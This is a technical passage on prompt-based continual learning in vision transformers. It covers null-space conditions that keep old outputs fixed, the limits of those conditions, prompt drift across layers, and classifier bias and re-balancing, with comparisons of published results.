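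Keeping the scores fixed means that $QK_P^{\top}$ must be the same before and after the update. The constant $b_K$ cancels, which leaves

$$QW_K^{\top}\left[\text{LN}(P+\Delta P)-\text{LN}(P)\right]^{\top}=0$$

If this holds, the softmax receives the same numbers as before and returns the same weights. The only part of the output that can still change is $S_PV_P$, and its change is

$$S_P\left[\text{LN}(P+\Delta P)-\text{LN}(P)\right]W_V=0$$

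when the output stays the same. Lu and colleagues drop $W_V$, since the whole product is zero whenever the part before $W_V$ is. With several heads this makes the condition slightly stricter than it has to be.

Both equations contain the difference between two normalised prompts. That is awkward because the standard deviation of $P+\Delta P$ is not a simple function of $\Delta P$. Lu and colleagues therefore assume that the update leaves each prompt vector's mean and standard deviation unchanged. The difference then reduces to $\Delta P/\sigma_P\odot\alpha$, and after dropping the scales they arrive at

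$$QW_K^{\top}\Delta P^{\top}=0\qquad\text{(affinity condition)}$$

$$S_P\,\Delta P=0\qquad\text{(aggregation condition)}$$

The affinity condition applies to each prompt token separately. For every old query $q$ and every prompt token's update $\Delta p$, $qW_K^{\top}$ must be at right angles to $\Delta p$. Under the aggregation condition, changes in different prompt tokens can offset each other. If an old token gives weights of 0.2 and 0.1 to two prompt tokens, training may move the first by some vector $u$ and the second by $-2u$, because $0.2u-0.1\times2u=0$. For a second old token with weights of 0.1 and 0.1, the weighted sum would still change by $-0.1u$, so these moves are allowed only if no old token has such weights.

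### What the LayerNorm assumption leaves out

The assumption about the mean is easy to meet, because it only requires the numbers in each $\Delta p$ to sum to zero. The assumption about the standard deviation is harder to meet, because it requires the centred prompt vector to keep its length and so stay on the surface of a sphere. A straight step leaves that surface. If the centred vector has length 1 and takes a step of 0.1 at right angles to itself, its new length is $\sqrt{1.01}$, so the standard deviation rises by about 0.5%. A projection can't prevent this, because it confines updates to a flat space. Lu and colleagues instead add a training penalty on changes in the mean and standard deviation. This does not give an exact solution, so they list the assumption among the limitations of their method.

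The last step of the derivation is also inexact, for a reason unrelated to the assumption. After normalisation, the update to prompt token $m$ is $\Delta p_m/\sigma_m\odot\alpha$. The factor $1/\sigma_m$ does not affect the affinity condition, because it only rescales numbers that are already zero. But $\alpha$ scales each coordinate by a different amount, so perpendicular vectors may no longer be perpendicular. The exact condition therefore replaces $QW_K^{\top}$ with $QW_K^{\top}\text{diag}(\alpha)$, which multiplies each column by the matching number in $\alpha$.

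The reverse holds in the aggregation condition, where $\alpha$ is harmless and $\sigma_m$ matters. Suppose an old token gives weights of 0.2 to each of two prompt tokens whose standard deviations are 1 and 2. Moving the prompt tokens by $u$ and $-u$ satisfies $S_P\Delta P=0$. After normalisation the moves become $u$ and $-u/2$, so the weighted sum changes by $0.1u$, ignoring $\alpha$. Dividing each column of $S_P$ by the standard deviation of its prompt token corrects the condition.

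### Separate prefix keys and values

Most prompt-based continual-learning methods use prefix tuning, according to *One-Prompt Strikes Back* (2025), and there the conditions are simpler. If the method inserts its trained keys $K^P$ and values $V^P$ after the layer has applied its own matrices, neither LayerNorm nor $W_K$ stands between the trained numbers and attention. The conditions become

$$Q\,(\Delta K^P)^{\top}=0,\qquad S_P\,\Delta V^P=0$$

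and they are exact, with no assumption about means or standard deviations. If the method inserts the trained vectors before the matrices, without normalising them, $W_K^{\top}$ returns to the first equation and $W_V$ multiplies the second on the right.

A deep prompt has to satisfy both conditions with one update, but a prefix has separate keys and values, so its keys can move in any direction orthogonal to the old queries, however the values change. With only one prompt token, the aggregation condition forces $\Delta v=0$, because a softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. A deep prompt with a single vector could then not move at all, while a prefix could still update its key.

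Protecting only the keys or only the values is not enough. Bui and colleagues point out that *One-Prompt Strikes Back* uses a training penalty to preserve old prefix keys but leaves the values free to drift, and they attribute part of the remaining forgetting to this. In the opening example, the output fell from 1.5 to 0.5 because the value could change even though the key was fixed.

### Necessary and sufficient

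The attention weights stay the same if and only if the affinity condition holds. If the scores are unchanged, so are the weights. Conversely, suppose the weights are unchanged, and let $Z$ be the denominator of the softmax. Real token $j$ has weight $e^{s_j}/Z$, and a prompt update can't change $s_j$, so $Z$ must be unchanged. Prompt token $m$ has weight $e^{s^P_m}/Z$, so $s^P_m$ must be unchanged too.

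Adding the same constant to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, so different scores can normally produce the same weights. Lu and colleagues mention this ambiguity as one reason the attention equation is hard to solve directly. It can't arise here because a prompt update can't change the scores of the real tokens.

This equivalence holds exactly as stated for a prefix. For a deep prompt, it holds for changes in the normalised vectors, and it applies to $\Delta P$ only if the LayerNorm assumption holds and $\alpha$ is included.

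For the output, the two conditions together are sufficient but not necessary. Three kinds of update break at least one of them and do no harm:

- **Swapping two prompt tokens.** If two tokens trade places, keys and values together, the sums in the attention formula contain the same terms in a different order. Every old output stays the same, although the two rows of $\Delta P$ may be large.
- **Rescaling a deep prompt vector.** Doubling a vector doubles its mean and its standard deviation, so LayerNorm returns the same result. The score and the value do not change, yet $\Delta P$ equals the whole vector and will usually violate both conditions as Lu and colleagues write them.
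- **Cancellation.** In the last row of the opening table, a higher score and a lower value gave the original output of 1.5.

Changes to a prompt's key and value can cancel for one old query but not for another. Suppose the real token's key is 0 and the update moves the prompt's key from 0 to ln 3. For an old query of 1, the output stays at 1.5. An old query of 2 also gave 1.5 before the update, but its score for the prompt is now 2 ln 3. The weights become 0.1 on the real token and 0.9 on the prompt, and the output becomes 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5/3 = 1.6. An update that has to work for thousands of old queries can't rely on such coincidences, so the two conditions are a reasonable target even though they rule out some updates that would leave the outputs unchanged.

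A condition for unchanged outputs can also be too weak. Adding the same vector $u$ to every prompt key shifts all of a query's prompt scores by the same amount. The relative weights of the prompt tokens stay the same, and so does $o_{\text{prompt}}$, but the share of attention $\lambda$ changes. Bui and colleagues compare old and new behaviour with a softmax over the prompt tokens alone, which does not detect this change. The problem is clearest with one prompt token, because a softmax over a single token gives it a weight of 1 whatever its key is.

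### A simpler condition that misses two things

Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, had already derived a condition without the matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$:

$$X\Delta P^{\top}=0,\qquad P\Delta P^{\top}=0$$

They stack prompt and image tokens into one matrix $Z$ and write the scores as $W_qZZ^{\top}W_k^{\top}$. The frozen matrices stand on the outside of this expression, so it seems enough to keep $ZZ^{\top}$ the same, and after they drop the small term $\Delta P\Delta P^{\top}$ the two equations above follow. But with one token per row, the scores are

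$$QK^{\top}=ZW_QW_K^{\top}Z^{\top}$$

and the frozen matrices stand in the middle. They turn the image token's vector before it meets the prompt's, so a right angle between the original vectors does not guarantee a score of zero.

A two-dimensional example shows the gap. Let the image token $x$ and the prompt vector $p$ both be $(1,0)$, and suppose that $W_QW_K^{\top}$ swaps the two coordinates. The example omits LayerNorm and the factor $\sqrt{d_k}$. The matrix turns $x$ into $(0,1)$, so the attention scores of $x$ with the prompt and with itself are both 0, and the prompt gets half of the attention. Adding $\Delta p=(0,1)$ to the prompt satisfies both of Qiao and colleagues' equations, because the update is orthogonal to both $x$ and $p$. But it raises the prompt's score from 0 to 1 and its share of attention from 0.50 to 0.73.

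In this example, the simpler condition allows an update that changes the attention, and it also forbids one that leaves the attention unchanged. The update $\Delta p=(1,0)$ violates the condition because its product with $x$ is 1, but the prompt's score stays at 0.

The condition protects the scores in special cases. If $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity matrix, the condition agrees with the affinity condition. More generally, the scores are protected if the matrix maps every old token's vector to a linear combination of old token vectors, but pre-training does not guarantee this.

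The other gap concerns the prompt's value. Qiao and colleagues analyse only the attention scores, and Lu and colleagues note that their derivation leaves out the aggregation step. A deep prompt's value is its vector multiplied by $W_V$, so if $W_V$ is invertible, any change to the vector changes the value. Suppose $W_V$ in the example is the identity matrix. Even if the prompt's share of attention stayed at 0.5, the update (0, 1) would move the prompt's value from (1, 0) to (1, 1) and the output by (0, 0.5).

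Qiao and colleagues also merge their two equations into one. They compress the matrices $X$ and $P$ to the same size, add them, and require $(X+P)\Delta P^{\top}=0$. This is weaker than the two equations because $X\Delta P^{\top}$ and $P\Delta P^{\top}$ can cancel without either being zero. For example, if $x=(1,0)$ and $p=(0,1)$, the update $(1,-1)$ is at right angles to their sum, $(1,1)$, but not to $x$ or $p$. In a longer paper, *Gradient Projection For Continual Parameter-Efficient Tuning*, Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the summation fails when the two sets of vectors point in very different directions, so they combine only vectors with similar directions.

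That longer paper proposes one equation, $x\Delta E=0$, for prompts, prefixes, adapters and LoRA, where $E$ is whatever the method trains. The equation is sound for LoRA because the correction multiplies the input directly. If $x\Delta W_{\text{down}}=0$ and the compressed vector $y=xW_{\text{down}}$ satisfies $y\Delta W_{\text{up}}=0$, then $xW_{\text{down}}W_{\text{up}}$ is unchanged. The equation also holds for adapters, because the input to the non-linear function is unchanged. For a prefix key $k$, however, the score is $xW_Qk^{\top}$, and the paper removes $W_Q$ because it is frozen. That step is invalid in general, and a $W_Q$ that swaps coordinates gives the same counterexample as before.

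*Beyond Anti-Forgetting* (2024) applies the simpler condition beyond image models, to prompts for a frozen language model that answers questions about images. It requires the prompt's update to be at right angles to the image and instruction embeddings, and the updated prompt to keep its length. These constraints also leave out the frozen matrices. When Lu and colleagues tried the simpler condition in their own set-up, it prevented much less forgetting than the affinity condition did.

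### Why exact null spaces run out

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its rows. If a matrix has $d$ columns and rank $r$, its null space has $d-r$ dimensions, and an update has no effect exactly when it lies in that null space. Adding rows can raise the rank but never lower it.

Suppose each prompt vector has three entries, and the old queries, after multiplication by $W_K^{\top}$, are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These two vectors have rank 2, so training can still move the prompt along the third axis. If another old query maps to (1, 1, 1), the rank rises to 3 and only $\Delta P=0$ satisfies the affinity condition.

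Real models can run out of null space quickly. Lu and colleagues show that with several heads the update must satisfy the conditions for all of them together, so the heads' matrices are stacked on top of each other. ViT-B/16 has 12 heads per layer and 197 tokens per image, so for the affinity condition a single image contributes 12 × 197 = 2,364 rows to a matrix with 768 columns. Each head compares vectors of 64 numbers, so 64 independent queries are enough to cover all of a head's directions, and 12 heads of 64 make 768. In principle one image could therefore exhaust the null space. In practice it may not, because the patches of one image resemble each other and some directions get almost no use. But the first task on CIFAR-100 has 5,000 training images, which give about 12 million rows.

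The aggregation condition is tighter still, because $S_P$ has only one column per prompt token. Lu and colleagues train four prompt tokens in each layer, so four old queries with linearly independent attention weights on the prompt are enough to raise the rank to 4, which leaves no exact update. A longer prompt has more columns, but even 25 are few compared with the 2,364 rows from one image. Some exact updates remain possible if the prompt is redundant. For example, two prompt tokens with identical keys always receive identical weights, so their columns are equal, and training can move their values by the same amount in opposite directions without affecting the output for an old image.

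In a deep prompt, if the affinity condition leaves $R_1$ of the 768 directions free and the aggregation condition leaves $R_2$ of the four, training can set only $R_1\times R_2$ numbers. With $R_1=100$ and $R_2=1$, that is 100 out of 3,072. If either count reaches zero, the prompt can no longer change. In a prefix, the keys can keep changing after the values no longer can, or the reverse.

Exact protection also makes new tasks harder to learn. Suppose a query from a new image, after multiplication by $W_K^{\top}$, is a combination of old ones, such as the sum of two. If an update leaves the scores of both old queries unchanged, it leaves the new query's score unchanged too. An update that satisfies the affinity condition therefore can't change the new query's attention to any prompt token, although it can still change the values if the aggregation condition allows. The restriction is greatest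 for new images that resemble old ones, because their queries lie in directions that the old tasks have already used.

Researchers encountered this problem in ordinary networks before they applied the idea to prompts. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Restricted Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Continual Learning*, describe the forbidden space as the combined spaces of all earlier tasks and warn that the best solution for a new task may lie inside it. Hess, Tuytelaars and van de Ven (2023), in *Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning*, add that a strict constraint also prevents any later improvement on the old tasks, and that these methods struggle or break down when the inputs of different tasks overlap heavily.

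Because exact null spaces may not exist, Lu and colleagues use approximate ones made of the directions in which the old data has the least weight. An update along such a direction still has a small effect. If an old query has a component of 0.05 in that direction and the prompt moves by 2 along it, the score rises by 0.1, which multiplies the prompt token's unnormalised weight by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. These small changes add up over many training steps, unless the steps point in different directions.

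*Dynamic Cross-Modal Prompt Generation for Multimodal Continual Instruction Tuning* (2026) imposes the condition outside attention, by applying the null-space rule to the linear layers of a network that generates prompts from the input. If every layer gives the same result for an old input, the input receives the same prompt, and nothing inside the frozen model changes. But old inputs also use up the available update directions in the generating network, so the rank problem returns there. The paper justifies the method with a first-order analysis, which ignores effects that grow with the square of the update.

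### How far outputs can drift when the keys are fixed

If the prompt keys stay fixed, so do all the attention weights, and the drift has a simple upper limit. Let $w_m$ be the weight that an old token gives to prompt token $m$. Its output changes by the weighted sum of the changes in the values, so

$$\|o'-o\|=\Big\|\sum_m w_m\Delta v_m\Big\|\le\sum_m w_m\|\Delta v_m\|\le\lambda\max_m\|\Delta v_m\|$$

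where $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector and $\lambda=\sum_m w_m$ is again the prompt's share of attention. A proof in *Mixture of Experts Meets Prompt-Based Continual Learning* contains the same kind of inequality: if the gate stays fixed, the change in the output is at most the sum of the changes in the experts' outputs, each multiplied by its gate weight.

In the earlier case of 25 prompt tokens next to a standard image, $\lambda$ was 0.11. If no prompt value moves by more than 1, the output of that head can't move by more than 0.11, and it moves that far only if all the values move by 1 in the same direction. If they move in unrelated directions, the changes partly cancel, so the typical drift is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{25}=5$, or about 0.02. The opening example had only one prompt token, with a share of 0.5, so when its value moved by 2, the output moved by the full limit of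 1.

The limit no longer holds once the keys can change, because $\lambda$ can then grow. Suppose a prompt gets 1% of the attention from old images, and an update raises all its scaled scores by 3. Its unnormalised weight grows about twentyfold, and its share rises to 17%. A small share of attention after the first task therefore does not guarantee a small effect after the tenth. This is a reason to protect a shared prompt's keys even when the prompt seems to matter little to the old images.

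### From one layer to the next

The conditions so far apply to a single layer and assume that its input for an old image has not changed. This is always true of the first layer. If the first layer's prompt update satisfies both conditions exactly, its attention output stays the same. The rest of the layer processes each token separately with frozen weights, so the second layer's input also stays the same. The same argument applies to each later layer, so if the conditions hold exactly in every layer that has a prompt, the final feature does not change.

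This chain of reasoning fails if the solution is only approximate. Suppose the first layer's prompt update slightly changes the old image's vectors. The real tokens then have different queries, keys and values in the second layer, and the backbone passes this error on even if the second layer's prompt has not changed. If that prompt has changed, its update was at right angles to the old queries but not necessarily to the new ones, which adds a further, usually smaller error.

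Let $e_\ell$ be the size of the difference in the old image's vectors when they enter layer $\ell$, and let $g_\ell$ be the most by which the layer can stretch a small difference between two inputs. If $\delta_\ell$ is the new error that the layer's own prompt update causes, then

$$e_{\ell+1}\le g_\ell e_\ell+\delta_\ell$$

and $e_1=0$. Each layer's contribution is multiplied by the stretch factors of all the later layers, and the final difference is at most the sum of these products. The table gives this limit for a model with 12 layers, with a new error of 0.01 in every layer that has a prompt. The stretch factors are invented for illustration.

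| Stretch factor per layer | Prompts in all 12 layers | Prompts in the first 6 layers only |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1.1 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

A transformer adds each step's output to its input, so an error carries forward unless a later step cancels it. This makes factors far below 1 unlikely. The last column corresponds to methods like the one Bui and colleagues used on CIFAR-100, where only the first six layers have a prefix. The other six layers add no new error, but they pass on the error that reaches them and may amplify it.

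Errors also build up over time. Lu and colleagues summarize each task's queries and attention weights only once, right after training on that task, because the old images are not available later. If the prompts in the early layers have drifted slightly by the tenth task, an image from the first task produces slightly different queries in the later layers. The stored summary no longer matches these queries exactly, so the method protects directions that are slightly out of date.

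Prompts that enter only at the input are harder to protect because their vectors pass through the later layers. Even if an update leaves every image token unchanged in the first layer, it changes the prompt tokens' outputs, so the second layer computes different keys and values from them. Qiao and colleagues' second equation, $P\Delta P^{\top}=0$, is meant to handle the prompt tokens' own queries. An exact condition would also have to cover the attention scores between the prompt tokens' queries and the image tokens' keys. Those scores depend on $\Delta PW_QW_K^{\top}X^{\top}$, which is the transpose of $XW_QW_K^{\top}\Delta P^{\top}$ only if $W_QW_K^{\top}$ is symmetric. Lu and colleagues' derivation avoids these problems because it covers deep prompts, whose outputs never reach the next layer.

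A small drift in the feature does not always change the predicted label. The gap between the scores of two classes $a$ and $b$ is $(w_a-w_b)\cdot\phi$, where $w_a$ and $w_b$ are their classifier weights and $\phi$ is the feature. If the feature drifts by a distance $e$, the gap changes by at most $\|w_a-w_b\|\,e$. For example, if $e=0.21$ and $\|w_a-w_b\|=4$, the gap can change by up to 0.84. An old image that the model classified with a gap of 1.5 keeps its label, but one with a gap of 0.5 may lose it.

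## How much a shared prompt drifts, and how much the classifier does

The affinity and aggregation conditions separate harmless updates from harmful ones, but they do not predict how much damage ordinary training does without them. Published results disagree about that. In *OVOR*, Huang, Chen and Hsu (2024) trained a single prompt through ten tasks and found that it hardly moved. Lu and colleagues (2024) and Bui and colleagues (2026) found clear forgetting when they trained a shared prompt without protection, and attributed it to drift in the prompt. Part of the explanation is the classifier, which can lose old classes even if no feature moves.

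### A prompt that barely moves

Huang and colleagues' method, OnePrompt, is prefix tuning with one prefix shared by all tasks. The prefix has 5 key-value pairs in each of the first two layers of ViT-B/16 and 20 in each of the next three, and every task trains the same 107,520 parameters. At test time, OnePrompt needs half the computation of methods with a prompt pool, because those first run each image through the unprompted backbone. On ImageNet-R, split into ten tasks, OnePrompt's final accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 69.3% for L2P, 71.5% for DualPrompt and 74.9% for CODA-Prompt, three earlier methods with prompt pools.

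To look for drift on ImageNet-R, they then compared the prompt before and after each task by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two vectors point in the same direction. They also measured how accuracy on each task changed between the end of training on that task and the end of the sequence. For this test they told the model which task each image came from, so it had to choose among only 20 classes.

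| Task | Prompt similarity before and after training on the task | Change in the task's accuracy by the end, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | | +2.05 |
| 2 | 99.26% | +1.64 |
| 3 | 99.60% | +1.34 |
| 4 | 99.53% | +0.40 |
| 5 | 99.78% | +0.61 |
| 6 | 99.81% | +0.24 |
| 7 | 99.87% | +0.23 |
| 8 | 99.82% | −0.04 |
| 9 | 99.88% | +0.36 |
| 10 | 99.89% | |

Accuracy on old tasks rose by 0.76 points on average. This is likely because the tasks are random groups of classes from one image set, so training on later tasks continues to adapt the prompt to paintings and sketches.

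When the same method was not given the task's identity, forgetting was 5.4 points on ImageNet-R, 4.8 on CIFAR-100 and 10.2 on CUB-200. Huang and colleagues therefore agree that forgetting occurs with a shared prompt. They attribute it to confusion between tasks in the classifier, and suggest that the features remain stable because the trained parameters are only about 0.3% of the model.

### What these measurements can miss

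A cosine similarity of 99% allows more movement than it seems to. If two vectors have the same length and a similarity of 99.26%, the distance between them is $\sqrt{2(1-0.9926)}$, or 12% of that length. After nine such updates, the similarity between the first and last versions of the prompt would be about 97.5% if each update turned it in an unrelated direction, and about 80% if all of them turned it the same way.

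Bui and colleagues draw each number in the initial prompt uniformly between 0 and 1. Two unrelated prompts drawn this way already have a similarity of about 75%, because all their numbers are positive. A similarity of 99% is therefore weaker evidence of stability than it would be for a prompt whose initial numbers scatter around zero.

How much an attention score changes depends on how the key's change lines up with an old query. Suppose a prompt key has length 20 and an old query has length 10, in a head where $\sqrt{d_k}=8$. A 12% change moves the key by 2.4. If the change points along the query, the scaled score moves by $10\times2.4/8=3$, which multiplies the prompt token's unnormalised weight by about 20. If the change is at right angles to the query, the score does not move, even though the cosine similarity between the old and new keys is the same in both cases.

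A prompt with few trained parameters can still change the features. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2024), in *Reflecting on the State of Rehearsal-Free Continual Learning with Pretrained Models*, trained one prompt token at the input of a ViT-B/16, which is 768 numbers or less than 0.001% of the model. The token raised final accuracy on ImageNet-R to 73.0%, from 66.0% for a classifier on the unprompted features. If 768 numbers can change the features that much, a prompt of 107,520 numbers can also change them enough to lower accuracy.

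The accuracy test is better evidence because it measures harm directly, but it detects only confusion between classes of the same task. Suppose an old photograph scores 5.0 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", both from task 1, and 4.5 for "horse" from task 2. If drift lowers the cat and dog scores to 4.2 and 2.1, the model still answers "cat" when it is told the image comes from task 1, but answers "horse" when it has to choose among all the classes. Giving the model the task's identity removes the confusion that the classifier causes, as Huang and colleagues intended, but it also hides any confusion between tasks that drift causes.

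Their feature comparison has a similar gap. It measures how similar the features of a task's test images are before and after the model trains on that task, with results between 90.6% and 93.4%. The drift that matters for forgetting is the change in the features of images from earlier tasks, which this comparison leaves out.

### Training differences that could explain the disagreement

Bui and colleagues also use prefix tuning with a single shared prefix, in a method called TEA-Prompt that adds protection for old tasks. Their baseline, the shared prefix without that protection, is close in design to OnePrompt, but on CIFAR-100 it forgot more than OnePrompt and had lower final accuracy.

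| On CIFAR-100, ten tasks | OnePrompt | Unprotected baseline for TEA-Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with a prefix | First 5 | First 6 |
| Key-value pairs in all layers together | 70 | 150 |
| Initial learning rate | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Passes through each task's data | 20 | 50 |
| Final average accuracy | 85.60% | 83.44% |
| Forgetting | 4.79 points | 6.48 points |

Huang and colleagues measure forgetting by subtracting final accuracy from the best earlier accuracy. The result is never smaller than the measure Bui and colleagues use, so the real gap in forgetting may be wider than the table shows.

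The learning rate and the length of training seem the most likely cause. Both groups use versions of Adam, which changes each number in the prompt by at most roughly the learning rate per step, and both lower the rate gradually towards zero. With 5,000 images per task and 128 per step, the OnePrompt run takes about 780 steps, and a number that always moved in the same direction could travel about 0.4. In the TEA-Prompt setting it could travel about 4.9, more than twelve times as far. Real steps mostly cancel, so the actual distances are much shorter, but the TEA-Prompt setting still allows far more movement.

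Thede and colleagues also varied the size of a shared input prompt from about 50 numbers to 153,600, and forgetting rose fairly steadily with size on all six image sets they tested. They used learning rates of 0.01 to 0.1 for the prompt, ten to a hundred times Huang and colleagues' rate, and much lower rates for the classifier. Elastic weight consolidation, a standard method that penalises changes to parameters that mattered for earlier tasks, raised their prompts' accuracy from 73.0% to 75.3% on ImageNet-R and from 87.0% to 87.4% on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 gain is smaller than the spread between runs.

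Prefix depth explains less of the forgetting. When Huang and colleagues spread the prefix over all 12 layers, with five pairs in each, forgetting fell from 5.4 to 4.9 points on ImageNet-R and rose from 4.8 to 5.6 on CIFAR-100. Both changes are similar to or smaller than the variation between runs.

The form of the prompt may matter more in Lu and colleagues' experiments, which use deep prompts. A deep prompt's keys and values can't change separately as a prefix's can, so a training step that improves a value for a new task can also shift the attention of images from earlier tasks.

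Bui and colleagues attribute forgetting mainly to drift in the prompt's attention, but they infer this from the improvement that their protection against it brings and do not report how far old features move. Huang and colleagues measured feature movement, but only at a low learning rate and on one image set. Neither study separates the forgetting caused by feature drift from the forgetting caused by the classifier. A direct test would train a new classifier on all the classes twice, once with each task's features as they were just after that task and once with the features after the last task. Any drop in accuracy from the first to the second would come from the features, because both classifiers would have seen every class together.

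### A classifier on features that cannot move

The harm done by the classifier is easier to isolate. Thede and colleagues removed the prompt and trained only a linear classifier, task after task, on the unchanged backbone's features. They compared it with a nearest-class-mean rule, which stores the average feature of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. Representations cannot drift in either case. The nearest-class-mean rule also gives the same answers in any task order, because each average depends only on its own class.

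The table gives final accuracy in percent on nine image sets, along with results for a shared prompt of five tokens at the input. The last column adds re-balancing, a correction to the classifier explained below.

| Image set | Linear classifier, no prompt | Nearest class mean, no prompt | Shared prompt | Shared prompt, re-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.1 | 80.7 | 87.0 | 88.3 |
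| ImageNet-R | 66.0 | 53.3 | 72.1 | 74.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 49.8 | 45.3 | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| DomainNet | 63.7 | 45.2 | 66.4 | 63.1 |
| ObjectNet | 55.1 | 51.2 | 61.4 | 60.0 |
| OmniBenchmark | 70.3 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 75.4 |
| CUB-200 | 74.6 | 85.1 | 81.4 | 84.8 |
| Cars | 36.5 | 35.6 | 46.6 | 37.2 |
| Caltech-256 | 94.7 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.7 |

On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, the linear classifier scores 10.5 points below the nearest-mean rule on identical features, so the entire gap comes from the final layer. That gap is larger than the average forgetting many papers report for complete prompt methods. In 2024, OnePrompt, which also trains a shared prompt, scored only 72.2% on CUB-200, lower than the nearest-mean rule, which trains nothing.

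The nearest-mean rule loses on seven of the nine sets. It loses by 18.5 points on DomainNet, where a single average describes a class badly because one class can include photographs, clip art and quick sketches.

Thede and colleagues also measured accuracy within each task. On CUB-200 and OmniBenchmark, the linear classifier beat the nearest-mean rule on this measure, sometimes by a wide margin. It could distinguish classes it had learned together but failed when comparing classes from different tasks. These two datasets suffer most because closely related classes often fall into different tasks. A classifier that learned swans in one task and ducks in another can give both high scores for the same bird.

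### Why scores from different tasks don't compare

Suppose training on a new task compares the scores of all the classes seen so far. An old class $c$ is then never the right answer. For an image with feature $\phi$, one step of gradient descent changes the class's weights by

$$\Delta w_c=-\eta\,p_c\,\phi$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $p_c$ is the probability the model currently gives to that class. The step lowers the old class's score for every feature that resembles $\phi$, and there are no old images to raise it again. The model ends up choosing new classes too often, which is the bias towards recent classes that many papers describe.

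Huang, Thede, Bui and their colleagues all mask the scores of other tasks during training. The loss for an image of class $y$ in task $t$ then compares only the classes $C_t$ of that task:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{c\in C_t}e^{s_c}}$$

The weights of old classes receive no gradient, so they don't change. But adding 10 to every score in $C_t$ doesn't change this loss. Training therefore never determines how high the scores of task 3 should be relative to those of task 7, even though the model picks the highest score across all tasks at test time.

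Thede and colleagues attribute the linear classifier's weakness on CUB-200 to poor calibration and a bias towards recent classes. On frozen features, masking should remove most of the bias, since each task's images then update only that task's weights. Side effects such as weight decay could bring some of it back, because weight decay shrinks all weights a little at each step, including old ones that no longer get any gradient.

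Changes to a shared prompt can also give the newest classes an advantage, even when masking protects the old class weights. The newest weights fit the features that the prompt produces now, while older weights fit features from an earlier version of the prompt. Representation drift can therefore look like a bias in the classifier.

### Teaching the classifier to doubt

Huang and colleagues try to make scores comparable without any old data. For the last fifth of training on each task, they freeze the prompt and train only the classifier, using real features and artificial ones called virtual outliers. To make the outliers, they select the real features that lie farthest from the others, add random noise to them, and keep the results that land farthest from all the real features. With 20 classes per task, their ImageNet-R settings give 200 selected features and 3,200 outliers.

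An extra term in the loss uses the quantity

$$E=-\log\sum_{c\in C_t}e^{s_c}$$

which is roughly the negative of the highest score. The term penalises real features whose $E$ is above −24 and outliers whose $E$ is below −3. In effect, a real feature should get a top score of around 24 from its own task's classifier, and an outlier should get no more than about 3. This fixes the level that the masked loss leaves open. The hope is that an image from another task looks like an outlier and gets low scores.

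The method raised OnePrompt's accuracy from 73.3% to 75.6% on ImageNet-R, from 85.6% to 86.7% on CIFAR-100 and from 72.2% to 78.1% on CUB-200. It also improved L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt on every dataset that Huang and colleagues tried. The largest gains came on CUB-200, where the linear classifier trails the nearest-mean rule by the most. Because this stage changes only the classifier, the gains support their view that much of the loss arises in the classifier.

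Forgetting did not always fall, and on ImageNet-R it rose slightly, from 5.4 to 5.8 points. Final accuracy there still improved, because accuracy just after each task improved even more. Giving the extra stage 30% of the training instead of 20% lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R from 75.6% to 74.0%, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the prompt having too little time to train.

### Re-balancing with stored statistics

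Re-balancing, also known as task-adaptive prediction, uses a summary of the real other tasks, whereas virtual outliers stand in for unknown ones. After each task, re-balancing records the mean and spread of each new class's features. It then draws artificial features for every class seen so far from normal distributions with those means and spreads, and trains only the classifier on them, with no masking. A single loss then covers all the classes, with equal numbers of features from each. If the method stores a mean and a variance for each of the 768 numbers in a feature, 200 classes need 307,200 numbers, almost three times as many as OnePrompt's prefix.

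Bui and colleagues ran an ablation on CIFAR-100, adding one component at a time to a shared prompt. Re-balancing the classifier raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.7% and cut forgetting from 5.3 to 3.7 points. Protecting the prompt's attention, the last component added, raised accuracy by 1.3 points and cut forgetting by 1.0. In a separate single run with that protection but without re-balancing, accuracy was 87.4%, 3.2 points below the complete method. In these results, correcting the classifier helps more than protecting the prompt, which fits badly with their claim that attention drift is the main cause of forgetting. The order in which components are added can affect how much each seems to contribute, but re-balancing had the larger effect both when added early and when removed at the end.

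*One-Prompt Strikes Back* (2025) reports a much smaller gain in its own ablation on CUB-200, from 85.4% to 86.0%. The method had already improved on a plain shared prompt's 75.2% by training only a few prompt tokens for each image and discouraging overuse of the same ones. Bui and colleagues tested a simpler version of that selection on CUB-200, without re-balancing, and got 68.9%, compared with 79.1% for the corresponding step in the 2025 ablation. This ten-point difference between similar set-ups makes it hard to say how much of the problem on CUB-200 comes from the classifier.

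The paper attributes OVOR's lower accuracy to interference in the shared prompt, as each task overwrites what earlier ones stored. In its 2025 comparison on CUB-200, OVOR scores 77.5%, while HiDe-Prompt, which uses separate prompts for each task, scores 85.6%. But HiDe-Prompt also re-balances its classifier, and OVOR does not. When Thede and colleagues turned re-balancing off, HiDe-Prompt's accuracy on CUB-200 fell from 87.4% to 82.7%. If re-balancing made as much difference in the 2025 comparison, it would account for more than half of the gap.

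Re-balancing a shared prompt can also do harm. In Thede and colleagues' table, it helps on six of nine datasets, including a gain of 5.3 points on OmniBenchmark, but lowers the score by 3.3 points on DomainNet and 9.4 on Cars. The average barely changes, from 70.5% to 70.6%. For HiDe-Prompt, re-balancing helps on every dataset, adding 10.2 points on Cars and raising the average from 69.3% to 72.9%.

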